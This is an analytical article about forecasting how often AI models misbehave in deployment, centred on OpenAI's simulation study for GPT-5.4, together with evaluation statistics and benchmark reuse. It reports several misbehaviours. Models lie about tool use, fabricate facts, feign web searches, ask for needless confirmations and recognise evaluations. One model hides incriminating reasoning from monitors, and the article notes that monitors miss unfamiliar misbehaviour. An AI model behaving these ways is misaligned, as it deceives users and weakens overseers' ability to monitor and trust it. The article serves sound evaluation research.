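The twenty categories fall into two groups. Eleven cover unsafe content, such as harassment, help with violent crime, and replies that reinforce a user's delusions. The other nine cover misaligned behaviour, such as inventing the result of a web search or claiming to be working in the background, and include one category for remarks in the language model's reasoning that it is being evaluated. The measurement window ran from day 7 to day 21 after release, 12 to 26 March, and yielded about 700,000 conversations. Williams and colleagues registered three hypotheses:

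- H1: the simulation forecasts the rates better than simply repeating the rate of the previous version, GPT-5.2.
- H2: it forecasts them better than estimates from Challenging Prompts, OpenAI's standard test set of real prompts that had caused failures before. This comparison covers only nine of the unsafe-content categories.
- H3: no new kind of misaligned behaviour occurs in ChatGPT traffic at a rate of about 0.003% or more.

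They filed the first registration on 6 March 2026 and say this was before the release. But the system card is dated 5 March, and the window opened on 12 March, seven days after release, which also implies a release on 5 March. A difference in time zones could explain the discrepancy. It hardly matters for the test, since no conversations from the window existed on either day.

After the release, the researchers made their simulation more realistic, and on 20 April they registered new forecasts. They left the categories, window, hypotheses and scoring unchanged. By their account, nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until 21 April, so the revised forecasts were outcome-blind even though GPT-5.4 had been in public use for over six weeks. Outsiders cannot verify this, because the outcomes were in OpenAI's own logs. There is better evidence for the March forecasts, because OpenAI had published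 eleven of them in the system card.

The revision seems to have made the forecasts more accurate. For disallowed sexual content, OpenAI forecast about 47 replies per 100,000 in the March system card and 92 in April, and the observed rate was 110. The April forecast was closer to the observed rate than the system card's in eight of the eleven categories. This comparison is rough because the measurement had probably changed too. The rate for GPT-5.2 is about 60 in the system card and 89 in the later study.

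Once they had seen the outcomes, the researchers found two mistakes in the baselines. An error in the code had made the Challenging Prompts estimates worse than they should have been. Someone had also copied GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 when it was 267.7. Both mistakes favoured the simulation. Williams and colleagues report the tests at every stage:

| Stage | Hypothesis | Categories won | Mean difference in NLL (nats per 100,000 outputs) | One-sided p |
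|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of 6 March | H1 | 11 of 20 | +4.8 | 0.64 |
| | H2 | 7 of 9 | −5.8 | 0.13 |
| Forecasts of 20 April | H1 | 12 of 20 | −7.8 | 0.20 |
| | H2 | 8 of 9 | −9.2 | 0.006 |
| After corrections | H1 | 11 of 20 | +3.2 | 0.66 |
| | H2 | 6 of 9 | −6.1 | 0.047 |

Negative differences favour the simulation. H1 had no support at any stage, but the copying error had a large effect. Correcting 74 to 267.7 improves the baseline by about 221 nats per 100,000 outputs in that one category. Averaged over twenty categories, this is 11 nats, which accounts for the whole change from −7.8 to +3.2, so the simulation had appeared to be ahead only because of the error.

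H2 is harder to judge. The result of 20 April was outcome-blind, but the simulation beat a baseline that contained a coding error. The final result uses the correct baseline, but the researchers computed it after seeing the outcomes, and they say nobody should call it confirmatory. It is also close to the 5% threshold. Of the 512 sign combinations in the sign-flip test, 24 favoured the simulation at least as much as the real one did, and two more would have put p above 5%. However, the correction made the baseline stronger, which a team looking for a favourable result would not do, so I count H2 as moderate evidence that the simulation forecasts rates better than Challenging Prompts.

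### Winning eleven categories without a better average

The table shows some of the categories behind the final result for H1, with rates per 100,000 replies. The last column gives the simulation's NLL minus the baseline's.

| Category | Forecast | GPT-5.2's rate | Observed | Difference (nats per 100,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 267.7 | 322.3 | +99.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 11.0 | 35.2 | +57.0 |
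| Concealed uncertainty | 339.0 | 244.0 | 246.8 | +13.8 |
| Harassment | 36.5 | 56.0 | 63.4 | +7.6 |
| Violence | 11.5 | 11.4 | 13.7 | −0.01 |
| Hate | 25.1 | 17.9 | 39.0 | −6.0 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 22.6 | 45.0 | 17.6 | −10.3 |
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 65.0 | 206.8 | −97.4 |

The eleven wins add up to about 125 nats and the nine losses to about 189. Many of the wins were tiny. In the violence category, the forecast was 11.5 and the baseline 11.4, which counts as a win but adds almost nothing to the total. The two largest losses, fabricated facts and calculator hacking, together exceed all eleven wins combined. The simulation would have beaten the baseline if the researchers had not tracked fabricated facts, and would have lost by a wide margin if they had not tracked lying about tools. The verdict on H1 therefore depends heavily on three of the twenty categories.

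Scoring the same forecasts in other ways doesn't support H1 either. OpenAI's announcement of the study, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), gives a median factor error of 1.5 over all the releases as its main accuracy figure. The median calculated from the published rates for GPT-5.4 alone is about 1.5 for both the simulation and the previous rate.

The same goes for correlation. Williams and colleagues found a correlation of 0.91 on the log scale across 60 pairs of forecast and outcome (twenty categories in each of three releases). Forty of those pairs come from GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, whose outcomes the researchers could already have known. For GPT-5.4 alone, the outcomes correlate at about 0.88 with the simulation's forecasts and about 0.87 with GPT-5.2's rates. Lying about tools has been far more common than extremist content in every version, so anyone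 who knows the earlier figures can predict that it will be again.

Williams and colleagues point instead to the categories in which the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation had a smaller factor error than the previous-rate baseline in 8 of those 11 categories, against 3 of the 9 where the rate changed less. They suggest that their software has a fixed bias that matters most when little has changed. They may be right, but splitting the categories this way would produce some of this pattern even without such a bias. The baseline predicts no change, so its factor error equals the factor by which the rate changed. Selecting the categories that changed by at least 1.5 therefore selects those in which the baseline was wrong by at least 1.5. A forecaster with a typical error of 1.5 should beat the baseline in most of those categories and lose to it in most of the others. Forecasters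 also can't identify these categories before release, because the selection depends on the outcome.

The simulation is arguably more useful than a baseline that predicts no change, because developers worry most about categories that will get much worse, and that baseline can never warn of them. GPT-5.2's rate of lies about tools was 65 per 100,000. The simulation forecast a rate of 198 for GPT-5.4, which was a useful warning, as the observed rate was 207. But the warning is less valuable because the same method also predicted a large fall in calculator hacking, and that rate tripled.

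Public accounts have mostly omitted H1, the primary hypothesis. Neither OpenAI's announcement nor The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* mentions that it failed. The announcement compares the simulation with its baselines on the categories that changed a lot, and The Decoder's article leads with how often the simulation correctly predicted the direction of those changes.

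### The search for new kinds of misbehaviour

H3 is a different sort of prediction because it concerns failures that have no grader yet. The researchers needed to know how common a new kind of misbehaviour had to be for them to expect to find it. They registered three numbers for this, assuming at most ten new kinds, accepting a 5% chance of missing any of them, and requiring at least ten examples of a kind in the sample.

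Sharing the 5% among ten kinds leaves 0.5% for each. The threshold is therefore the lowest rate θ at which a sample of N conversations has at most a 0.5% chance of containing fewer than ten examples:

Pr[Binomial(N, θ) < 10] ≤ 0.05 / 10

For rare events the count depends almost entirely on the expected number, N × θ. If the expected number is 20, fewer than ten examples will turn up about 0.5% of the time. So

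θ ≈ 20 / 700,000 ≈ 0.0000286

or 0.00286%, which is one conversation in 35,000. Known failures are easier, since a grader can look for them directly, and OpenAI puts the limit for measuring those at about one in 200,000 messages.

The audit of real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour, as H3 predicted. But the derivation accounts only for the chance that examples are missing from the sample. It assumes that the audit has perfect recall, meaning that it finds every kind with ten or more examples in the sample. Ten conversations among 700,000 are easy to overlook, and if the audit overlooked them, H3 would still appear to be correct.

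The researchers have one piece of evidence on recall. Their audit of a simulated GPT-5.1 deployment found calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had run a search. This is the only significant new misalignment they know of in ChatGPT during the period. Williams and colleagues call the evidence limited because it concerns a single, fairly common behaviour. They also already knew about the behaviour when they ran the audit.

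A better test of recall is to hide something known from the auditor. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes such a test of the monitor that watches the company's internal coding agents. OpenAI deleted a known category of misbehaviour from the monitor's instructions and checked whether the monitor still caught examples of it. The monitor grades severity from 0 to 4. Of the examples at severity 3, 95% still got at least a 2, but fewer than half got a 3, and OpenAI's human reviewers mainly read transcripts marked 3 or 4. This was a different monitor on different traffic, but the result suggests that perfect recall for unfamiliar misbehaviour is a generous assumption.

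### Where the errors came from

Calculator hacking was also the largest miss among the forecasts for GPT-5.4. The predicted rate was 1.7 per 100,000 and the observed rate was 35.2, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 21, and underestimates are the dangerous kind of error. At the observed rate, a sample of 700,000 contains almost 250 cases, so counting noise cannot explain the gap.

A forecast like this can go wrong in two ways. The simulation may not reproduce the real product, or people may talk to GPT-5.4 about other things than they discussed with GPT-5.2. Williams and colleagues separated the two after release by running GPT-5.4 on prefixes from its own real conversations. This gives a third rate, 5.4 → 5.4, which splits the error into two factors:

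forecast / observed = (rate in 5.4 → 5.2 / rate in 5.4 → 5.4) × (rate in 5.4 → 5.4 / observed rate)

The first ratio measures the effect of changed conversations, because it compares the same version in the same simulated environment on two sets of conversations. The second measures the effect of an imperfect simulation, because it compares simulated and real replies to the same kind of conversation. Suppose the forecast is 30, the rate in 5.4 → 5.4 is 20, and the observed rate is 40. Changed conversations made the forecast too high by a factor of 1.5, and the simulation made it too low by a factor of 2. These errors partly cancel, so the forecast is too low by a factor of only 1.33.

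Imperfect simulation caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so almost all of the factor of 21 for calculator hacking comes from the simulated environment. The researchers suspect that the main cause was a sampling pipeline that differed from the product's, and they say they have since fixed it. The forecast for lying about tools, which also involves tool use, was within 5% of the outcome, but nobody could have told in advance which of these two forecasts to trust. OpenAI concedes that occasional large errors raise doubts about every large change the method predicts.

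The developer can do part of this check before release by simulating GPT-5.2 on GPT-5.2's own conversations and comparing the simulated rates with the known ones. If the simulated rate for a category is off by a factor of ten, the simulation's forecast for the new version deserves little trust. The registered forecasts were single numbers, but the developer could have used errors measured this way to give each one a range.

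The other source of error, changes in the conversations, was smaller but not negligible. The researchers took their GPT-5.2 conversations from 11 December 2025 to 31 January 2026, so the newest was forty days old when the measurement of GPT-5.4 began. They wanted a long window to even out seasonal changes, but later found that a typical category's rate varied more within the life of one version than between one version and the next, which is a reason to use the most recent conversations. OpenAI also changes the instructions that ChatGPT receives while a version is in use, so part of this variation may not come from users. These results all come from successive versions of one product, and a version with a new tool would attract requests that no old conversation contains.

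### Simulating tools for coding agents

Replaying a conversation is fairly simple when the reply is only text. But a coding agent may call hundreds of tools in one task, and each call can read or modify files, servers and databases that have since changed. Nobody can restore them all to their earlier state. Running an unreleased agent on the live systems could cause the damage that the forecast is about.

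Williams and colleagues had a second language model invent the tool results. They tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's own employees had given to Codex, chosen from those for which they had the complete state of the code. The simulator could draw on four things:

- the original run, so that an identical call gets an identical result and a network failure happens again;
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which the simulator can run commands that don't need the network;
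- a database of past tool calls and their results;
- read-only access to network services.

To measure realism, OpenAI showed a GPT-5.4-based judge the real continuation of a task and a simulated one, in random order, and asked which was real. The judge mistook the simulated continuation for the real one 11.6% of the time with none of the four aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, about the 50% expected from guessing.

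This shows that one judge could not tell the difference, and the judge may not have been very good. The real continuation came from GPT-5.4 and the simulated one from GPT-5.5, so the judge also missed any difference in their working habits. The simulator was also GPT-5.4. The researchers had improved the simulator and the judge in turn over eight rounds, which makes the test harder than it would have been with an untrained judge, but it still measures how realistic the simulation looks rather than the rate of misbehaviour. A comparison of failure rates is more relevant. When they simulated GPT-5.4 on its own coding tasks, the rates of misaligned behaviour were, in OpenAI's words, "just about, within error bars" of the real ones. They also forecast that GPT-5.5 would be more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories, but they published no later outcome for it.

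### Using the same grader before and after release

GPT-5 Thinking graded both the simulated replies and the real ones, with the same instructions, so the comparison is like for like.

The drawback is that the test doesn't measure the grader's own mistakes. Strictly, each forecast predicts how often this grader will flag a reply, as Williams and colleagues acknowledge. They reused graders that OpenAI had validated for its system cards. But in five of the twenty categories the observed rate was below 10 per 100,000, so one false alarm in every 20,000 good replies would account for half or more of the flags. The low rates show that false alarms are rare, but not that the flagged replies were real failures.

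OpenAI has found mistakes of this kind by examining the cases behind a score. It found that GPT-5.5 scored badly on hateful content in the Challenging Prompts tests because of requests to translate hateful text, which OpenAI's policies allow. People could check the flags by hand for the rarest categories, though privacy rules for users' conversations may prevent this. At a rate of 4.6 per 100,000, a sample of 700,000 contains only about 32 replies flagged for extremism.

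The grader's errors also don't always cancel. OpenAI removes names and other identifying details from conversations before using them, and suspects this causes false alarms for fabricated facts, possibly more for one version than for another. Fabricated facts was the category that contributed most to H1's failure. If the same thing happened with GPT-5.4, part of that result is due to how the data was handled rather than to the forecasting method.

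Another weakness is that the graders for misaligned behaviour rely on the language model's written reasoning. They count a fact as fabricated when the reasoning indicates that it isn't true. If a later version of the model stopped writing this down, the forecast and the observed rate would both be low, and the prediction would appear to be confirmed.

### Forecasts in later system cards

OpenAI published another forecast of this kind in the system card for GPT-5.5, dated 23 April 2026. The company estimated that about 56 of every 100,000 replies would violate its harassment policy. It called the method experimental and warned of sometimes significant biases.

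Two months later, OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) that it could not fairly check those forecasts. It had changed its simulation so much that the rates it now measured for GPT-5.5 were not comparable with the ones it had predicted. The predictions were public and dated and the conversations had taken place, but the measuring procedure had changed. To avoid this, a developer has to keep the old graders and software working until the outcome is known, or run the old and new versions side by side for one release. OpenAI said it would prioritise such checks in future system cards.

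The same document contains forecasts for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of three new versions, including 8.6 harassing replies per 100,000. To forecast a change between versions, OpenAI now compares a simulation of the new version with a simulation of the old one, so that a bias common to both cancels out. The figures for GPT-5.4 allow a rough test of this method. Multiplying GPT-5.2's real rate by the simulated change gives a better forecast than the registered one in four of the nine categories with published figures, and an equal or worse one in the other five. The correction therefore doesn't obviously help, at least with the older versions.

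For GPT-5.6 Sol, this comparison predicted about the same amount of disallowed content overall, with 40% more sexual content and roughly 40% fewer bad replies about mental health. OpenAI counted a change as significant at the 10% level and did not correct for the number of categories, so with around ten categories, one significant change would be expected by chance. The simulation seems to have improved. When OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 on its own conversations, the simulated rates differed from the real ones by a median factor of 1.2, and the larger errors were mostly in rare categories, where noise could explain them.

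In September 2026 OpenAI again used the method on coding agents, simulating more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks for its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). It found about 53% fewer flags at severity 3 or above for GPT-6 Astra than for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company presents this as a sign of risk inside OpenAI, not as a direct measure of what outside users will encounter. The monitor again judged misbehaviour from the written reasoning, and the system card reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information there. Some of the fall in flags could therefore be due to the monitor missing more misbehaviour, and running the same monitor on Astra's real coding work would not show how much.

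## Red-team prompts and benchmarks as sources of test data

OpenAI could test its forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 700,000 fresh conversations because it runs the product. Most evaluators have to reuse existing data: red-team prompts kept because they provoke failures, benchmarks built to rank systems, and incident reports filed because a regulator requires them. The way each collection was selected often excludes most of the cases that a prediction about ordinary use covers.

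Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, want red teams to question a system's design and the organisation behind it as well as search for flaws. With either approach, a red team has no reason to keep the thousands of ordinary prompts that caused no failure, so the failure rate in its files depends largely on how it searched.

Red-team prompts can give the wrong direction for a change in a chatbot's failure rate, as well as the wrong rate. Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 conversations are hard ones of the kind red teams collect. The old version of the chatbot fails in 20 of the hard conversations and 40 of the others, and the new version fails in 10 of the hard ones and 80 of the others. The failure rate on the red team's prompts falls from 20% to 10%, but the rate in real use rises by half, from 60 to 90 failures per 100,000 conversations.

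### OpenAI's Challenging Prompts

The Challenging Prompts are real prompts on which earlier models failed. OpenAI introduced this kind of test set because its models had become nearly perfect on the older set, so their scores no longer showed small changes in safety. OpenAI warns that error rates on the new set do not represent average traffic. The set covers the weak points of older versions and may miss weaknesses that first appear in a new version.

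An earlier test set, used for GPT-4.5, had a more explicit selection rule. OpenAI took the public chat collection WildChat and selected the 200 conversations in each category whose last user message scored highest on an automatic moderation tool. Because the rule is stated, a reader at least knows which conversations a failure rate on this set describes.

The table compares GPT-5.4's failure rates on Challenging Prompts with the rates that Williams and colleagues later observed in real use.

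| Category | Challenging Prompts | Real replies, per 100,000 | Ratio of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 16.9% | 13.7 | 1,230 |
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 | 330 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 | 150 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 | 60 |

No single conversion factor would turn the first column into the second, and the order of the categories also changes. Violence looks worse than sexual content on the test prompts, but sexual content is eight times as common in real use.

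Williams and colleagues therefore fitted a separate conversion for each category, using three earlier versions, GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2:

log q = α log x + β

Here x is a version's failure rate on the Challenging Prompts, q is its failure rate in real use, and α and β are parameters fitted by least squares. GPT-5.4's failure rate on these prompts was then substituted for x.

For violence, the three test scores were 9.1%, 14.5% and 9.1%, and the real rates were 7.7, 11.3 and 11.4 per 100,000. The fitted line passes through about 9.4, the geometric mean of 7.7 and 11.4, at a score of 9.1% and through 11.3 at a score of 14.5%, which gives a slope α of 0.4. GPT-5.4 scored 16.9%, so the forecast was about 12 per 100,000, close to the real rate of 13.7.

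The forecast for sexual content was badly wrong. The three versions scored 5.4%, 6.6% and 3.9%, and their real rates were 69.4, 53.0 and 88.7, so the version with the best (lowest) score had the highest real rate. The fitted slope is about −1. When GPT-5.4 scored a poor 6.7%, the fit predicted a low rate of 53.9, but the real rate was 110.2. The slope for violent wrongdoing is also negative. Each line has two parameters and was fitted to only three points, so a chance pattern can easily determine it.

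Still, the nine forecasts were off by a median factor of only 1.9, compared with 1.5 for deployment simulation. The largest errors came where GPT-5.4 had no failures on the test prompts. For non-violent wrongdoing, the forecast was 0.7 per 100,000 and the observed rate was 11.4. For extremism, the forecast was 0.1 and the observed rate was 4.6.

### Predicting only the direction of change

A developer can also skip the fit, compare two versions on the same prompts, and predict that the real rate will move in the same direction as the rate on those prompts. Williams and colleagues tried this for nine categories over three releases. In the 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, Challenging Prompts predicted the right direction in 7 and deployment simulation in 12.

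Extremism accounts for three of the six misses. All four versions from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 had a failure rate of 0.0% on the extremism prompts, while the real rate went from 0.1 per 100,000 to 2.0, then 0.8, then 4.6. Williams and colleagues counted each of these ties as wrong. That is fair if the question is whether the prompts could have warned of the changes, but a test that shows no change is different from one that shows a change in the wrong direction. Without extremism, the prompts get 7 of 10 directions right and the simulation gets 9 of 10, and the whole difference comes from violent wrongdoing in two releases. The simulation's three correct directions for extremism rest on rates of one or two per 100,000, so luck probably helped.

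The comparison also depends on when OpenAI ran the tests. In the figures that Williams and colleagues used, GPT-5.4 did worse than GPT-5.2 on hate and on sexual content involving minors, and predictions based on those figures matched real increases in both categories. Seven weeks later, OpenAI published new figures for GPT-5.2 in the GPT-5.5 system card. Its failure rate had risen from 2.1% to 7.3% on hate and from 0.9% to 5.2% on sexual content involving minors. GPT-5.4's figures had not changed, so it now appeared better than GPT-5.2 in both categories, and predictions based on the new figures would have been wrong. OpenAI notes that it retests the latest versions of its older models and that results vary somewhat.

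### What a test without failures can show

The extremism prompts raise the more general question of how much to conclude from zero failures. Kaur (2026) calculates an answer in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. The paper is a preprint, but Kaur describes the mathematics as elementary, and it is easy to check.

Take two hypotheses about an AI system's failure rate on a certain kind of prompt. On the riskier hypothesis the rate is p_u, and on the safer one it is p_s. If the evaluator runs n independent prompts, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p_u)ⁿ on the riskier hypothesis and (1 − p_s)ⁿ on the safer one. The ratio of the two is

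Λ = [(1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s)]ⁿ

By Bayes' rule, a clean result multiplies the odds of the riskier hypothesis by Λ. Let τ be the factor that the evaluator wants to reach, for example 0.5 to halve the odds. The test is large enough if Λ ≤ τ. Taking logarithms gives n × ln[(1 − p_u)/(1 − p_s)] ≤ ln τ. The logarithm on the left is negative, so dividing by it reverses the inequality:

n ≥ ln τ / ln[(1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s)]

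Kaur's figures assume that the safer rate is half the riskier one:

| Riskier rate | Prompts needed to halve the odds | Prompts needed to cut the odds to a hundredth |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 13,862 | 92,097 |

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If the failure rate is 1% under the riskier hypothesis and 0.5% under the safer one, 520 prompts without a failure are more than enough to halve the odds of the riskier hypothesis. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result multiplies the odds by only 0.77, which lowers a 50% probability to 44%. Fewer prompts are needed when the two rates are further apart. With rates of 1% and 0.1%, 77 prompts without a failure are enough to halve the odds.

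Kaur derives τ from how bad each kind of mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe system is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and the two hypotheses start out equally likely, τ is 1/100 and the last column applies.

Kaur also argues that, above a certain failure rate, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single failure. This is correct, but readers may miss that both results can favour the safer hypothesis. If the riskier hypothesis puts the failure rate at 1%, it predicts about five failures in 520 prompts, while the safer one predicts between two and three. No failures would then favour the safer hypothesis by a factor of nearly 14, and a single failure would favour it by a factor of nearly 7.

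### When the prompts are not independent

The formula is valid only if the prompts are independent, but people often build benchmarks from a few templates and paraphrase each one many times. An AI system that refuses one paraphrase will probably refuse the next. Suppose the 520 prompts are 26 templates with 20 paraphrases each. In the worst case, the system fails on all 20 paraphrases of a template or on none, so the evaluator has only 26 independent trials. At 1%, a clean result then multiplies the odds by 0.88 instead of 0.07.

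The correlation is usually weaker than that. Survey statisticians divide the sample size by a design effect, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between them:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

With m = 20 and ρ = 0.1, this is 2.9, which leaves about 180 effective prompts. Kaur warns that the correction is approximate and recommends a beta-binomial model, which lets the failure rate vary between templates. With the same correlation, that model leaves about 280 effective prompts. Both figures exceed the 138 required, so Kaur's conclusion about AdvBench at 1% holds if the correlation is modest, but not if it is strong. Developers almost never publish the figures needed to tell which is the case.

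Repeated sampling causes a similar problem. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports that 4 of 328 prompts drew a response more harmful than a standard refusal when Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt. Because this figure counts prompts, readers can't use it to calculate what share of the 1,640 responses were harmful, which is closer to what users would experience.

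Even 100,000 independent prompts would only put an upper limit on the failure rate for prompts of that kind. All the failures could come from a type of request that users make constantly but the test almost never includes. Kaur therefore says that a test with no failures puts no upper limit on the failure rate in deployment unless the evaluator assumes some link between test prompts and real ones. Kaur compared the wording of AdvBench and another benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. The benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to each other and 0.057 to the real queries. The real queries were ordinary ones, however, so the benchmarks may still resemble what real attackers type. In September 2026, OpenAI similarly cautioned in its GPT-6 Astra system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

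### Attacks that succeed against every system

Red teams often report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce a failure. An attack that works on every system can't help distinguish a risky system from an acceptable one, however high its success rate.

Kaur writes q₁ for the chance that an attack campaign succeeds against a risky system and q₀ for its chance against an acceptable one. A failed campaign multiplies the odds that the system is risky by (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀), and a successful one multiplies them by q₁/q₀. Kaur illustrates this with hypothetical percentages. If q₁ is 90% and q₀ is 10%, one failure cuts the odds to a ninth and one success raises them ninefold. If q₁ stays at 90% but q₀ is 85%, a failure cuts the odds only to two thirds and a success raises them by 6%. Five failed campaigns with q₀ at 85% are together weaker evidence than one with q₀ at 10%.

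To estimate q₁, a red team can attack a reference system known to have the dangerous capability. According to Kaur, laboratories often build such systems but almost never publish the success rate against them. Estimating q₀ is harder because it requires a system that everyone agrees is acceptable. Trials are also easy to overcount. If an expert sends a hundred prompts and adapts each one to the last reply, the whole campaign is one trial. A second trial requires a fresh start with another operator or random seed.

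### AI systems that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness, an AI system's ability to recognise a test, also undermines the independence assumption. If a system behaves well because it recognises every prompt as a test, 520 clean results share a single cause and provide little more evidence than one result would.

Williams and colleagues gave transcripts of GPT-5.2's work to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked it whether each came from a test or from real use. This detector labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.38% of production conversations. The evaluations ranged from school mathematics competitions to scenarios designed to elicit deception. The detector relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". Some of its mistakes on real conversations were understandable,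 because people quiz chatbots and paste in homework.

These percentages measure how recognisable a test is to a detector asked to look for one. GPT-5.2 was far less likely to write in its reasoning, unprompted, that it was being evaluated. In the alignment tests, which look for misbehaviour such as deception, it did so in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples, depending on the group of tests, compared with 0.018% in production. The researchers detected no such remarks in the capability tests, even though the detector recognised nearly all of those tests, so a recognisable test can still give a valid result. The detector study left out Challenging Prompts, which come from real users and may be harder to recognise.

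Souly, Kirk and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute explain in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) that clues that a scenario is a test can come from the task or from the environment. They built an imitation of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and ran ordinary tasks in it based on the institute's use of the real Claude Code. They showed Claude models pairs of transcripts, one real and one simulated, and asked which was the test. Most models did worse than chance, and the best was right 62% of the time. But the same models could pick out scenarios that gave them a chance to sabotage safety research.

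Better software can make the environment more realistic, but a system can still suspect a test if hardly anyone sets the task outside one. Souly and colleagues argue that this suspicion matters less if the same tasks also occur in deployment, because the system would be equally suspicious there. Their argument helps with ordinary coding jobs, but it gives less support to predictions based on red-team scenarios, which often involve situations that seldom or never occur in real use.

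### Benchmarks after years of reuse

People build benchmarks to rank systems, so they favour questions that some systems get right and others get wrong. They retire a set when every system does well on it, as OpenAI did with its older safety tests. A benchmark score therefore describes performance on questions near the limit of what systems could do when the questions were written, while real users ask many easier questions and some harder ones.

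Contamination, where test questions end up in a system's training data, adds another error. Suppose a system has memorised 30% of a benchmark's questions and can solve half of the rest. It scores 65%, and anyone who predicts 65% on new questions of the same kind will be 15 percentage points too high. Developers can cause a milder version of this error without any leak by testing many systems on the same questions and keeping the one that scores best.

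*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht et al., 2019) is the classic study of benchmark reuse. It tested image-recognition programs on new images for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two benchmarks that researchers had used for about a decade. Recht and colleagues followed the original procedures closely when collecting the new images, but accuracy was 3 to 15 percentage points lower on the new CIFAR-10 images and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet images. Programs that did better on the old images also tended to do better on the new ones, and by a larger margin. Recht and colleagues therefore concluded that accuracy fell probably because the new images were slightly harder, not because of years of tuning to the old ones. The old benchmarks still ranked programs well but overestimated their accuracy on new images, and a small difference in how people selected the images may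 have been enough to cause this.

A language model may be able to memorise a benchmark's answers, because its training data can include web pages that print them with the questions. Questions written after training ended avoid this problem, but their difficulty must still match that of the cases the prediction covers.

### Incident reports filed for regulators

Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, use self-driving cars to show what can go wrong with data that companies collect to comply with a rule. California required companies that tested such cars on public roads to report their mileage and their disengagements, the times when automated driving stopped and a human took over. The state's motor-vehicle department describes the reports as records of each company's own activity, although they look like a ranking. One company may test on quiet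 roads and another in a busy city centre, and the reports excluded testing outside California.

The federal crash reports have a more basic gap, because they don't include the distance driven. Reports about chatbots can similarly omit the number of conversations. A provider that reports 10 incidents in 20 million conversations has two and a half times the rate of one that reports 40 in 200 million, but it looks better if only the incidents are counted. A provider that monitors its product more carefully will also find and report more incidents.

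Lin and colleagues point to a study of Waymo's driverless cars as stronger evidence. It compared crashes over 7.14 million miles with estimates for human drivers. Researchers need the mileage to calculate a crash rate, and public crash databases lack it. The result applies only to roads and conditions like those the cars drove in. Because Waymo was involved in the study and had access to mileage that the public databases lack, Lin and colleagues want independent replication where possible.

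### Predictions that reused data can test

Selected prompts are the right test data when the prediction is about those prompts. "The next version will fail on fewer than 5% of the Challenging Prompts" is testable, as long as nobody trains the new version on them. Red-teaming also suits predictions that something cannot happen. If a developer predicts that no user will get a chatbot to reveal another customer's address, one reproducible success refutes the prediction, and a determined search is the fairest way to look for one.

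A search can also find types of failure that random samples miss. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of 1 million has less than a 10% chance of including it. A red team may find it in an afternoon, and the developer can then add it to the list of failures to measure. Reused data can also serve as fitting data, as in the forecast for violence.

An evaluator can sometimes correct for the selection. Suppose an automatic filter marks 10,000 of 1 million conversations as risky. The evaluator reads 5,000 of those and 5,000 of the other 990,000, both chosen at random, and finds 50 failures in the risky group and one in the other. The raw failure rate is 0.51%. Each conversation read from the risky group represents 2 conversations, and each one read from the other group represents 198, so the corrected total is 50 × 2 + 1 × 198 = 298 failures. That is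 a rate of about 0.03%, which means the raw rate was about 17 times too high.

Williams and colleagues suggest this kind of sampling for future versions of their method. It works only if every conversation had a known, nonzero chance of being selected. The Challenging Prompts don't meet this condition, because a conversation that older versions handled well had no chance of entering the set. The correction also depends heavily on the ordinary conversations, which a red team would have discarded. If the evaluator had found no failures among them, the estimate would have been 10 per 100,000, and with two it would have been about 50. Extra reading time is therefore best spent on ordinary conversations.

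## Public chat logs in place of private traffic

OpenAI based its forecasts for GPT-5.4 on conversations that only OpenAI can read. A regulator or a university group can't repeat those forecasts, but it can download conversations that people agreed to publish. If old public conversations gave roughly the same failure rates as recent private ones, outsiders could forecast a new AI system's behavior without the developer's logs. OpenAI tried this with WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations, and compared the results with the rates from its private conversations.

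### Who is in WildChat

For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) put two free chatbots on the website Hugging Face, one running on GPT-3.5 and one on GPT-4. Users did not need an account, but they had to agree twice to let the researchers publish their chats. The researchers collected 1,039,785 conversations from about 205,000 IP addresses between 9 April 2023 and 1 May 2024.

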